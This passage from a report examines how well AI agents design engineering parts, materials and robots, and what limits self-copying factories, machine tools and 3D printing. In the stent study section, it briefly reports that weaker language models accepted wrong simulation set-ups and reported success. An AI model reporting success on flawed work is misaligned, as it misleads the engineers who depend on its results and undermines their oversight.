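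*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight older models on assemblies and single parts, with one attempt at each task. For assemblies, the models received two bodies and had to find the faces or edges that join them, name the type of joint and work out how it moves. The best model got all of this right for 15.8% of 120 pairs. For single parts, 1,030 of 2,400 programs ran and produced a valid solid, but 58% of those solids broke at least one stated requirement. Newer models that can check and correct their work would probably do better.

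### Improving a part by simulation

A stent is a small mesh tube that a doctor expands inside an artery, often with a balloon. Expanding it permanently deforms the metal, and the strain concentrates at the bends in its zigzag struts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent design with about 1,650 adjustable values and allowed it 15 simulations of about two hours each.

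In each round the agent submitted up to three designs, along with its reasons and the results it expected. The software built and simulated them and returned the strain at every bend. The agent analysed these results with its own code and chose the next designs. It started with changes that affected whole families of bends and left corrections to single bends until the end.

After 15 simulations and $19 of language model use, the strain measure was 32% lower. Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part's surface in small steps, improved the same starting design by about 10% before it stalled. It did well when it started from a design the agent had already improved, so the two methods may work best together. The agent also seems to have learned from the simulations instead of relying only on prior knowledge about stents. When Starostina and colleagues shuffled the results between bends,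 it no longer aimed its changes at the bends under the most strain.

The advantage depends on the problem. A good conventional optimiser was competitive on a single bend with only four adjustable values. The reported checks on the stent were also simulations. In a more detailed simulation of the whole deployment, one of the agent's earlier designs had 14% less strain than the original. A person still had to set up the simulations, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

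### Engines that people built and fired

Jet engines are a harder test because they have to work outside the computer. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a spring 2026 project in which MIT gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with essentially unlimited use of leading language models.

By the end of May, two teams had completed full engine tests. One had relied heavily on AI to compare designs. Nobody on that team had worked on gas turbines before, but its small test combustor was the only one of the three finalists' to light on the first attempt. In the full test, however, the engine's rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winning team had resisted using AI, and its engine produced net thrust.

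The winners also knew more about jet engines beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI helped or hurt. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's gas turbine laboratory, said that manufacturing was still the rate-limiting step. Faster design would not have fixed the students' supplier problems. AI searches found suppliers who weren't interested in meeting their tight schedule, and the suppliers who delivered on time were ones the students already knew.

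Companies report more impressive results. Noyron, a program developed by the Dubai firm LEAP 71, turns performance targets into a complete engine shape by applying physical and manufacturing rules. Noyron designed a metre-tall rocket engine that the Chinese printer maker HBD printed in one piece in 289 hours, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*. The companies exhibited the engine at a trade fair in Shanghai, but the article doesn't report a firing. An earlier copper engine fired successfully on the first attempt, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*. LEAP 71's chief executive says the firm has fired different engine types within weeks of one another. All of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and none compares the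 engines with human designs for cost or service life.

### New materials

Better materials could matter a great deal to a fast-growing economy. Binder's solar panel, for example, would eventually need a perovskite without caesium.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network, had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy, so it shouldn't break down into them. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, about one in 500, which supports the predictions, but GNoME played no part in that work. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

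The same year, A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted compounds. Robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements, while software identified the products and adjusted the recipes. Szymanski and colleagues reported 41 successes in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had made nothing new. They estimated that two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different metals occupy the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each metal has its own positions, and the automated X-ray analysis was too crude to tell the difference.

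MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published in *Nature* in 2025, starts from a random arrangement of atoms and corrects it step by step until it forms a plausible crystal. Users can ask for a property such as stiffness. The researchers asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made one of the materials it suggested, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals. The two metals turned out to share positions in the crystal. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

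These three projects therefore led to at most 42 compounds that somebody made because a computer had proposed them, and possibly none was new. No company appears to have reported using any of them in production.

One reason for the low number is that predicting a crystal does not show how to make it. A new oxide, for example, needs its own starting powders, temperatures and heating times. AI-designed proteins largely avoid this problem, because cells can make many of them from a DNA sequence. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls for better robotic synthesis and for laboratories that produce samples in a shape instruments can measure directly, without compacting and cutting them first.

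Automated laboratories may be more useful for finding recipes than for finding new compounds. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran automated experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, which battery makers have used for decades. In only 18 experiments, they found that the films start to crystallise abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. Engineers need this kind of knowledge during ramp-up. But the scientific literature on this material is large, so the agents may have known roughly where to look, and a new material would be a better test.

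### Robot bodies and their controllers

A robot's body and its controller, the program that drives its motors, have to suit each other. A long-legged body needs a different gait from a short-legged one, so a designer who tests a good body with the wrong controller may reject it. Co-design programs therefore change both. Typically an outer loop generates a body, an inner loop trains a controller for it, and the outer loop uses how fast or how far the robot moves to select the next body. Training a controller for each body takes a lot of computation.

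Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in this way in the 1990s. According to *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025), most work since then has also been about movement, with little systematic work on robots that handle objects. A factory mostly needs robots that handle objects.

Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) made co-design much faster with a simulator that calculated how each small change to the body or its muscles would affect the distance travelled. Their program started from a block that couldn't walk and produced a walking design in 26 seconds. The researchers cast the robot in silicone rubber and powered it with air. It moved about half a body length per second, compared with a little under one for a person walking. The robot only walked, so the result mainly shows how quickly a computer can search for a design when the simulator calculates which changes would improve it.

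Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, ran a much larger physical test. They gave four leading language models a stock of about 3,000 toy-like bricks, gears, wheels and motors, and asked them to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. Each agent had 30 simulations to find a working design. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part. The researchers built 135 of the robots by hand and tested them on real obstacles.

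The first 15 designs built had all passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none crossed its obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. In the simulator, a common type of pin resisted more than five times as much twisting force as it did in reality. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, then requested measurements of the parts and used videos of the failures to correct the simulator. After that, 77% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality at the easiest difficulty level, 68% at the middle level and 42% at the hardest.

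The agents also watched videos of their own robots failing at the two easier levels and redesigned them. One round of redesign raised the share of robots that worked from 73% to 93%. Because the new designs were tested on the same obstacles, this shows that the agents can fix a failed design, but doesn't show that their first design for a new obstacle would be any better.

#### Comparisons with human designers

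Nehme and colleagues compared the agents with blind computer search, which found no working robot with the same budget. The agents did much better, but this result doesn't show how they compare with a good engineer.

*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, though only by calculation. An expert and a language model with human help each wrote a set of equations for choosing the parts of a small line-following robot. Only 42% of the designs favoured by the expert's equations met all the requirements in the AI-assisted set, and about 21% of those favoured by the AI-assisted equations met the expert's. The two sets differed most on the battery. The AI-assisted equations allowed for losses and assumed that only part of the listed energy was usable, while the expert's used all of it. This seems to favour the AI-assisted equations, but only a physical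 robot could show which set was more accurate.

*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compete by designing the body and controller of a robot that tries to push its opponent off a ring in simulation. The best robot, from GPT-6 Astra, won 91% of its matches. Most models did best when the test software ran a match after each revision and returned the results. With the same number of calls in an open workshop, where they could write their own tests, most models produced weaker robots. Sometimes a model's own tests poorly predicted how its robot would do in the tournament. An AI running a factory would constantly have to choose its own tests.

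### Whether the designs are simpler or quicker to build

An economy that copies its own machines would benefit most from designs with fewer parts that each take less work to make. But the median working robot design in the obstacle tests had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest working design for the same task. A quarter of the pieces only connected other pieces. Nehme and colleagues needed 43 seconds per piece, so a 114-piece robot took about 80 minutes to assemble and a 44-piece robot roughly half an hour.

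No task rewarded easy assembly, so the agents had no reason to make their robots easier to assemble. When the researchers asked for lighter robots, the agents typically cut the weight to between 52% and 70% of the first working design by removing structure the obstacle didn't require. They would probably cut assembly time as well if it were scored, though nobody has tried this on a machine that does useful work.

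Some other designs do have fewer parts. In 2018 General Motors and the software company Autodesk presented a seat bracket that merged eight parts into one and, by their account, was 40% lighter and 20% stronger. The silicone walker and the LEAP 71 rocket engine are also single pieces. But the engine took 12 days to print, so a machine with fewer parts isn't necessarily quicker to build.

Robots may also be the wrong target, since savings on buildings and machine tools help far more than savings on robots in Binder's model. None of these experiments involved asking an AI to design a press or lathe that takes less machining to make.

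### From single parts to a whole factory

A factory has to meet many requirements at once, and current agents handle combined requirements badly. In the obstacle tests, each model could design robots to cross nine or ten of the ten easiest obstacles when it used a separate robot for each. When Nehme and colleagues asked for one robot to cross all ten, the best design crossed six. The wall needs a long reach, the bridge needs a narrow body and the rope needs a light one. When specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and another agent combined their designs, three of the models reached seven in the best arrangement.

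If a factory needed 1,000 new parts and AI designed them as well as it designed robots for the two easier levels, about 270 would fail their first physical test. If each round of redesign fixed 72% of the remaining failures, as it did for the robots, 76 would be left after one round, 21 after two, and probably none after five. At ten weeks a round, which is how long a gearbox round would take with infinitely fast engineers, five rounds would take nearly a year. This estimate assumes that engineers can test every part separately, but many faults appear only once the parts work together.

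Reliability is a bigger gap. An obstacle robot passed its physical test if it succeeded once in three tries, but a factory machine has to succeed thousands of times in a row. Its worst faults may also take months to appear, and none of these experiments ran a machine for that long.

Test data is also scarce. The agents ran about 120 simulations for every robot that people built, and each physical robot took almost two hours to build, repair and test. Robots that assemble and test other robots would produce more data. Manufacturers already have a lot of data in their maintenance logs and scrap records, but they seldom publish it. AI engineers with access to those records would have a large advantage over the agents in these experiments.

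### A fast trend or a set of narrow results

Optimists can point to how quickly scores are rising. One new version of Claude raised the score on engineering drawings by 22 points. Agents went from no working robots to 93% at the easier levels once they could learn from measurements and videos. A CAD part costs $3 and a stent study $19, so a company could try thousands of designs for the cost of employing one engineer for a month. If scores on assemblies rise as fast as scores on drawings did, AI could be designing complete machines within a few years.

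Sceptics can answer that each success had a narrow goal and a test with a clear result. Factory design has neither, because engineers also have to decide what to optimise and which tests to trust. The same new version of Claude barely improved at building a part from a description or at changing one afterwards.

The optimists are probably right about single parts, since the improvement is large and the tasks resemble what engineers do. There is too little evidence to say whether they are right about whole machines. Their case would be much stronger if an AI designed a gearbox or a small lathe from a specification, and a workshop could make it in half the machine hours of the best human design, with the result lasting at least as long. It would also be stronger if the share of designs that work on the first physical attempt rose steadily, especially at the hardest level, where it is now 42%.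 The sceptics' case would be stronger if scores on drawings approached 100 over the next few models while scores on assemblies stayed low, or if the simulated gains shrank once someone made the parts in metal.

A cheap next experiment would be to repeat the obstacle tests with obstacles the agents have never seen, using assembly time as the score.

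## Special-purpose and general-purpose machines

The obstacle robots did better when each had only one obstacle to cross, and factory designers face a similar choice between special-purpose and general-purpose machines. A special-purpose machine, such as a press with a die for one model of car door, does one job quickly and cheaply. A general-purpose machine, such as a lathe, robot arm or humanoid, usually costs more per part, but its owner can switch it to other jobs, so a factory can use fewer kinds of machine.

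### When a special tool pays for itself

Suppose a set of dies costs $10 million and saves $50 per part compared with general-purpose machines. At 5% interest and 10% wear, owning the dies costs $1.5 million a year, so they pay off if the factory makes at least 30,000 parts a year.

If the economy doubles every six months, it grows at a continuous rate of about 139% a year, and the interest rate is about as high. Adding 10% a year for wear, the dies cost $14.9 million a year and pay off only above about 300,000 parts a year.

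Fast growth therefore favours general-purpose machines at first, but it also makes long production runs more common. If the economy grows by making more copies of the same products instead of more kinds of product, a run of 30,000 a year becomes 300,000 after 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. The break-even volume rises only once, while production keeps doubling, so more and more products would then justify special tools.

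A better design can also make the dies worthless before they have paid for themselves. If r is the sum of interest and wear, and the design changes after T years, the break-even volume is

200,000 · r / (1 − exp(−rT))

where 200,000 is the number of parts whose savings add up to $10 million.

| Time until the design changes | Parts per year to break even at 5% interest | The same, if the economy doubles every six months |
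|---|---|---|
| Never | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 years | 57,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 year | 215,000 | 380,000 |
| 6 months | 415,000 | 570,000 |
| 3 months | 815,000 | 960,000 |

Growth matters most for tools that would otherwise stay useful for years. If designs change every six months, special tools need very long production runs to be worth making in either economy. So superhuman engineers who kept improving every part would weaken the case for special tools, unless they left a good design alone for a year or so. Slow toolmaking also weakens the case. If the dies take three months to make and the factory pays for them at the start, it loses three months of growth on that money, which raises their cost by 41%.

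The result also depends on what makes up the $50. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, quotes a British official who reported after the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 that American factories used special tools for precision and to save labour. If the whole $50 is wages, and robots can do the same work for a twelfth of the price, the dies save only about $4 a part and so need a run of about 3.6 million parts a year. Dies that save machine time or steel keep more of their value.

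General-purpose machines have also improved. With numerical control, a program rather than an operator moves the cutting tool. According to Carlsson's *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, this made small-scale production cheaper relative to large-scale production. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe six such machines around a conveyor loop at the Ingersoll-Rand company, which mostly made hoists and winches. The system could make about 500 different parts with four people per shift. They report an estimate that the same output with manual labour would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. If so, each automatic machine did the work of about five ordinary ones, though it probably cost much more.

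### Why a small base needs few kinds of machine

Closure is the share of a production system's own parts, by mass or by number, that the system can make itself. The figure depends heavily on what the system starts with. NASA's study team, in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), imagined a row of robots that each lack only a fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into its neighbour, but contributes almost nothing to the copy. By the strict standard in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory has full closure only if it makes all of its parts and all the tools for making them.

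Filling one gap can open others. If a factory can't make springs, its engineers might add a spring-winding machine, which contains new parts that the factory may not be able to make either. Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires m new kinds on average. The full list then has

1,000 · (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m)

kinds of part. That is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends, as the NASA team pointed out. Standard bolts, bearings and motors that many machines share keep m low.

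A small base can also support only a few kinds of machine, because machines have a minimum practical size. The NASA team estimated that the smallest workable plant for extracting elements from lunar soil with acid would weigh about a tonne. If every machine weighed a tonne, a base with 100 kinds would weigh at least 100 tonnes, and one with 10,000 kinds would weigh at least 10,000 tonnes. Most of the machines in the larger base would stand idle, because the base would need so little of what each one makes. Once a small base has grown a hundredfold, it can keep many more specialised machines busy.

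American machine builders specialised for a similar reason. According to Rosenberg, until about 1840 each typically made a wide range of machines for customers nearby. Railways then made it cheaper to ship machinery, and many builders began making a narrow range of products for a larger market.

The first machines may not need to copy themselves. Fabbaloo's *3D printing the key to the solar system* (2016) describes a proposal for space industry that starts with machines too simple to copy themselves. Each generation builds a more advanced one, until the industry can make everything it needs.

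An industrial explosion on Earth would not start from such a seed. Freitas and Merkle note that America's factories, taken together, can already make more factories, though people run them. Closure matters more for a new kind of machine that could multiply faster than the rest of industry. The Autofac, for example, could double every five weeks only as long as its outside suppliers kept up.

### NASA's lunar factory

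At a summer study in 1980, the NASA team designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. The team chose this design because an earlier NASA group had calculated that a 100-tonne plant on the Moon would otherwise need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, as Freitas and Merkle recount. The factory's seed, the first set of equipment, would weigh 100 tonnes and cover a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts. The factory would use 1.7 megawatts of solar power and make its own weight in equipment in one working year. In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar panels are dark half the time.

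The team first chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year. It picked the mass partly because about four Apollo missions could have delivered that much, and the time for similar reasons. It then estimated that a factory producing 100 tonnes a year would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and use 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The chosen mass falls within that range, so the design is at least consistent. But the calculation is little evidence that a real factory would copy itself in a year, and the team called its numbers "only crude estimates".

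Earlier studies of factories in space had put closure at 90–96%. Designers call the rest "vitamin parts", which are light but hard-to-make items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for 100%, and according to Freitas and Merkle, its design reached this on paper by avoiding exotic elements. The table shows how much lunar soil the factory would need to process per kilogram of product, depending on the mix of materials it used.

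| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil processed per kg, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

With any of these mixes, the factory reaches 90% closure after processing 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. A 100-tonne copy would take 4,500 tonnes of soil with the first mix and almost 300,000 with the last. These amounts don't apply on Earth, which has concentrated ores, but each extra element still needs a mine and a refinery, and the economy has to copy those too.

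### Machine shops that copy themselves

Also in 1980, the engineer William Bradley asked whether an ordinary machine shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reprint much of his report. A lathe makes round parts and screw threads, a drill press makes accurately placed holes, and a milling machine cuts flat surfaces and grooves. Bradley's test was to take every machine apart, list the parts and check whether the shop could make each one. He concluded that a shop with skilled operators could pass if it were supplied with steel, power and some other items, including abrasives, heating equipment for hardening its tools, and belts or electric motors.

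Bradley thought that designers could simplify the shop, because it would need only a small part of its abilities to copy itself. A single machine with a wide table and standard holders might turn, mill and drill. It would need fewer spare parts and less space than three separate machines, but it could do only one job at a time. As the stock of machines grew, three specialised machines would soon copy faster than three combined ones, because nobody would have to keep changing the set-up.

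Bradley also wanted to replace the operators with computer-controlled robots. The shop would make most of the robots' parts itself, but the chips would have to come from outside. Such designs usually rely on outside microchips because a factory may need tonnes of equipment to make a few ounces of them. The NASA team allotted 7 of its lunar seed's 100 tonnes to chip-making. Today, a single lithography machine for the most advanced chips weighs more than that entire seed, although simpler chips can run a lathe.

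All of these machines are only designs. Nobody has built a system that copies itself from raw materials without human labour, and the RepRap printer, which prints some of its own plastic parts, falls far short of that. Freitas and Merkle mention Ford's River Rouge complex, which took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars, as an early case of nearly complete closure. But to copy itself, River Rouge would have had to make its own presses, furnaces and machine tools as well as cars and tractors.

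### How machine tools spread between industries

Rosenberg's history shows that nineteenth-century toolmakers often developed a machine for one product and then found other uses for it, so the line between special-purpose and general-purpose machines can move. The lathe that Thomas Blanchard built to shape gunstocks could also shape shoemakers' lasts, the wooden forms for making shoes. New turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a rotating head, first made bicycle wheel hubs and later crankpins for locomotives. Albert Pope built his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine plant, where he could use similar equipment. After 1900 the car industry became the toolmakers' biggest customer and bought 25–30% of their output.

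Guns, sewing machines and bicycles all need metal parts that someone has to turn, mill, drill and grind. Rosenberg called this shared need technological convergence. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) also stresses Rosenberg's idea of collective learning, in which toolmakers build up a pool of knowledge that serves many customers.

Convergence would help an industrial explosion, because much faster doubling requires gains in most industries at once. A better grinding machine would speed up production of bearings, gears and more grinding machines. It would do less for cement and chemicals, whose plants cut little metal. In the seventy years Rosenberg's history covers, people carried the knowledge from firm to firm, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI engineers could spread an improvement.

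### Humanoids in factories built for people

Humanoid robots are an extreme case of a general-purpose machine. They can use the stairs, benches and hand tools that factories already have, so an owner can automate a plant without rebuilding it. The case for them is strongest at the start of an industrial explosion, when almost every factory is still laid out for human workers.

Humanoid robots are still slow. The Chinese maker UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker robots were 30–50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). At that rate, a robot that never stopped would do as much in a day as 0.9 to 1.5 people working eight-hour shifts. People still had to change the robots' hands between tasks, and UBTech hoped to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027 (VnExpress, *Humanoid robots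 only half as efficient as humans*). The German research institute MERICS considers humanoids to be still in an early phase of prototyping (MERICS, *UBTech*).

Few robots have come close to running nonstop. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) reports that the humanoid Figure 02 worked 1,250 hours at BMW over about ten months. That is about four hours a day, though BMW may not have wanted more from a trial. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that Agility's Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours for several customers. It also reports the best continuous run, in which AGIBOT's G2 worked for 140 hours on an electronics line with a 99.9% success rate. iFactory's *Chinese Humanoid Manufacturing Adoption*, a vendor's page, gives the G2's speed as 310 units an hour and claims that it can switch to a new product in under four hours. At that speed, a 0.1% failure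 rate means about one failure every three hours. If each failure stopped an unattended line, the owner would need other robots to clear the faults.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a humanoid against a purpose-built arm on the same job. The closest recent figures for fixed equipment come from Strano and colleagues, who give 24 car rear floors an hour and a 97% yield for a conventional steel line. That job needs far more force than handling electronics, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show which type of machine is better. A factory would also use a humanoid to load the press, not to stamp the steel.

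Binder expects factories to move away from human workstations. He argues that production requires dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A robot arm with a screwdriver attached, for example, doesn't need fingers. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. If AI could do this programming, humanoids would lose much of their advantage, because owners could switch an ordinary arm to a new task almost as easily.

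Redesigned factories could quickly outnumber old ones. If the economy doubled every year and every new factory were laid out for machines, at most an eighth of factories would still have the old layout after three years. Humanoids would then be useful mainly for repairs, odd jobs, and work where designs changed too often to justify building a fixed machine. The change would take longer if builders copied existing plants to avoid the ramp-up that a new design requires.

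### What simpler robots could look like

The humanoid IRON, from the Chinese company XPeng, has 82 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and 22 of them are in its hands (iFactory). An ordinary industrial arm has six. Each additional movement usually needs a motor, a sensor and some kind of gear, any of which can fail. If every joint had a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, a six-joint arm would have a 94% chance of going a year without a fault, and an 82-joint robot would have a 44% chance.

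Standard modules would lengthen production runs. Suppose a factory makes 50,000 arms a year, each with six joints. If every joint has its own design, the factory makes 50,000 of each, far below the 300,000 that would justify the $10 million dies in a fast economy. With one design for all six, it reaches 300,000. But the shoulder joint carries much more weight than the wrist joint, so a single design would make the wrist needlessly heavy. Two or three sizes would probably be a better compromise.

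Simpler robots could also use fewer scarce materials. Most robot joints have magnets that contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Magnets made from iron oxide avoid rare earths but are only about a third as strong, so motors that use them have to be heavier. A humanoid has to carry that extra weight, so its other motors have to be bigger too. An arm bolted to the floor can have heavy motors in its base with little downside, and it needs no legs or battery.

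These savings would matter most in the first few years, when gearboxes and other robot parts might be in short supply. They would matter much less to the maximum growth rate, which even free robots would barely raise in Binder's model. Engineers would also have to redesign products to suit simpler robots. An arm with a two-fingered gripper can push a rigid plug into a socket but may struggle to thread a loose cable through a housing, so engineers might replace cables with rigid connectors.

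## How much of a factory 3D printing could make, and how fast

A 3D printer builds a part by adding material layer by layer, and it can switch to a different part as soon as someone loads a different file. Like other general-purpose machines, printers would let a small factory start with fewer kinds of equipment. Printing can also reduce the number of joints to assemble by merging several parts into one, as General Motors did with a seat bracket.

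*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a printer meant to make its own parts, and gives two more reasons for choosing printing. A printer puts little force on the part, so it doesn't need the heavy cast base that keeps a milling machine steady, and a small machine would struggle to copy such a base. The software is also simpler, because it cuts the shape into flat slices and fills each with lines, while a milling program has to steer a cutter around the part.

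Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 9)* describes printing as the key to keeping a self-copying system small, but notes that a printer has trouble building something as big as itself. The second RepRap printer, Mendel, took up 72 litres and could print objects of up to 5.6 litres. Such a printer has to make its copy in small pieces, which something else has to assemble. Foresight suggests adding a pair of remote-controlled hands, and a milling machine to improve the surfaces of the printed parts.

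### What slows down plastic printing

Most cheap printers push a plastic filament through a heated nozzle, which draws each layer as a row of thin beads. Go, Hart and two colleagues worked out what limits the speed in *Rate limits of additive manufacturing by fused filament fabrication* (2017):

- Pushing. A ridged wheel grips the filament and drives it forward. If it pushes too hard, it shears the plastic and loses its grip. The most force they measured was 59 newtons, about the weight of 6 kg.
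- Heating. The time heat takes to reach the middle of the filament grows with the square of its thickness. A filament twice as thick holds four times as much plastic per centimetre but has to stay in the heater four times as long, so thickness makes no difference. Melting more per hour takes a longer heater, which needs more force to push the plastic through.
- Moving. One litre of plastic in beads 0.5 mm wide and 0.2 mm high makes a line 10 km long. Halving the width and height of the bead quadruples the distance.

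Speeding up only one of filament feeding, heating and head movement helps little if another is already at its limit. Go and Hart (2017), in *Fast Desktop-Scale Extrusion Additive Manufacturing*, therefore changed all three. They cut a screw thread into the filament and drove it with a rotating nut, heated it with a laser, and moved the head with much stronger motors. The table gives their measurements, with weights for solid ABS, a common plastic.

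| Printer | Volume per hour | Weight per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stratasys Mojo, a desktop machine | 18 cm³ | 19 g |
| Stratasys Fortus 360mc, an industrial machine | 61 cm³ | 64 g |
| Go and Hart's prototype, average over a whole part | 127 cm³ | 133 g |
| The same prototype, nozzle running at full speed | 282 cm³ | 296 g |

The prototype made a small cup in just over six minutes. But the plastic was two to five times less stiff than ABS should be, and the head overshot sharp corners. Heat buildup also distorted the part until the researchers added a fan, so cooling becomes a fourth limit once the other three are removed.

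The easiest way to print faster is to use thicker beads, though this loses fine detail. A bead ten times as wide and ten times as high holds a hundred times as much plastic per metre. Very large printers use beads up to a centimetre wide to make furniture and vehicle bodies.

### What slows down metal printing

The most common way to print detailed metal parts is to spread a thin layer of powder, melt the part's cross-section with a laser, lower the bed and repeat. These machines build hundreds of grams per hour, while other processes build kilograms per hour, according to *Improved Productivity with Multilaser Rotary Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing*.

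Suppose a metal 3D printer's laser moves at one metre per second, its lines are 0.1 mm apart and each layer is 0.04 mm thick. It then melts 4 cubic millimetres per second, or about 114 grams of steel an hour. If the laser moves too fast, the pool of molten metal stretches and breaks up into beads. If its power is too high, the metal boils and leaves gas bubbles behind. Energy also limits the rate, because heating and melting a kilogram of steel takes about 1.25 MJ. A 400-watt laser could therefore melt at most 1.15 kg an hour, even if the metal absorbed all the light.

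Adding lasers raises the rate, and the largest machines have a dozen or more. The maker of the twelve-laser NXG XII 600 advertises up to 1,000 cm³ an hour, or 2.7 kg of aluminium, though workshops rarely reach advertised maximums. Spreading the powder then becomes the bottleneck. A part 400 mm tall has 10,000 layers, and at ten seconds each, the spreading alone takes 28 hours. A rotating bed could avoid this wait by receiving powder on one side while lasers melt the other.

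Cooper, Corman and colleagues (2017) found in *Note on the Rate and Energy Efficiency Limits for Additive Manufacturing* that build rates had risen about tenfold for laser metal printing and more than a hundredfold for plastic over the previous decade. But faster laser machines needed proportionally more power, so the energy used per kilogram stopped falling.

### Printing a car floor

Some carmakers now cast a car's aluminium rear floor in one piece, which makes a useful comparison because Strano and colleagues give the cost and output of the whole casting line. The line makes 23.6 good floors an hour with about $7.35 million of equipment. Assuming a floor weighs 50 kg, that is 1,180 kg an hour.

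| | Casting line | Printers at 0.3 kg an hour | Printers at 2.7 kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to form one floor | under 100 seconds | 7 days | 18½ hours |
| Machines needed for the same output | 1 line | about 3,900 | about 440 |
| Price per printer that would match the line's equipment cost | – | $1,900 | $17,000 |

Industrial metal printers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $500,000 each, printing with the slower machines would take about 270 times as much equipment as the casting line. Stamping and joining the floor from steel takes less than half the equipment that casting does, so printing compares even worse with stamping.

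Metal printing also uses much more energy than casting. A printer that draws 5 kW and builds 0.3 kg an hour uses 60 MJ per kilogram. Melting aluminium takes about 1 MJ per kilogram, so a foundry furnace that wasted four-fifths of its heat would use about 5 MJ. Plastic printing uses less energy than metal printing. The Mendel draws at most 60 watts, so it uses at most roughly 12 MJ per kilogram of plastic, less than half of what Binder allows for making polyethylene.

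The car floor is a somewhat unfair test, since printing is better suited to small parts in short runs than to large, plain ones. Prusa Research's *Injection Molding vs. 3D Printing* describes how the Czech printer maker switched the display case of one of its machines from printing to moulding. The mould cost €6,000 and each moulded case costs €0.18, compared with €0.25 to €0.32 for a printed one. Prusa puts the break-even point at around 80,000 cases, which matches the lower printing cost. At the higher one, it would be about 43,000.

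Fast growth would favour printing here, as it favours other general-purpose machines. With the same interest and wear as for the car-door dies, and the lower printing cost, the mould pays for itself at about 13,000 cases a year today. If the economy doubled every six months, the mould would need about 127,000 cases a year, or 180,000 if it took three months to make. The true break-even point would be lower, because Prusa's costs per case leave out the price of the machines, and printers tie up a lot of capital for each case they make.

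### How long a printer takes to copy itself

The printing time for a copy is

t = s · M / b

where M is the printer's mass, b is its build rate and s is the share of its mass that it prints. Suppose a metal printer weighs 1,200 kg and runs without a stop.

| Share of the mass it prints | At 0.3 kg an hour | At 3 kg an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 24 weeks | 17 days |
| Half | 12 weeks | 8 days |
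| A tenth | 17 days | 40 hours |

Printing everything at the slower rate takes about as long as Carl Feynman's full-sized machine shop of ordinary lathes and mills needs to copy itself. Printing only a tenth takes much less time, but other machines then have to make the remaining 1,080 kg, so the doubling time also depends on how fast those machines copy themselves.

Even if the casting line's press, furnace, moulds and fittings weighed 1,000 tonnes altogether, the line would produce its own weight in aluminium in 35 days, about a fifth of the time the slower printer takes. The line makes car floors, which can't be used to build another casting line. But a growing economy needs a lot of plain, heavy pieces such as frames, beams and machine bases, and a foundry can make them much faster than printers can with the same amount of equipment.

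### RepRap

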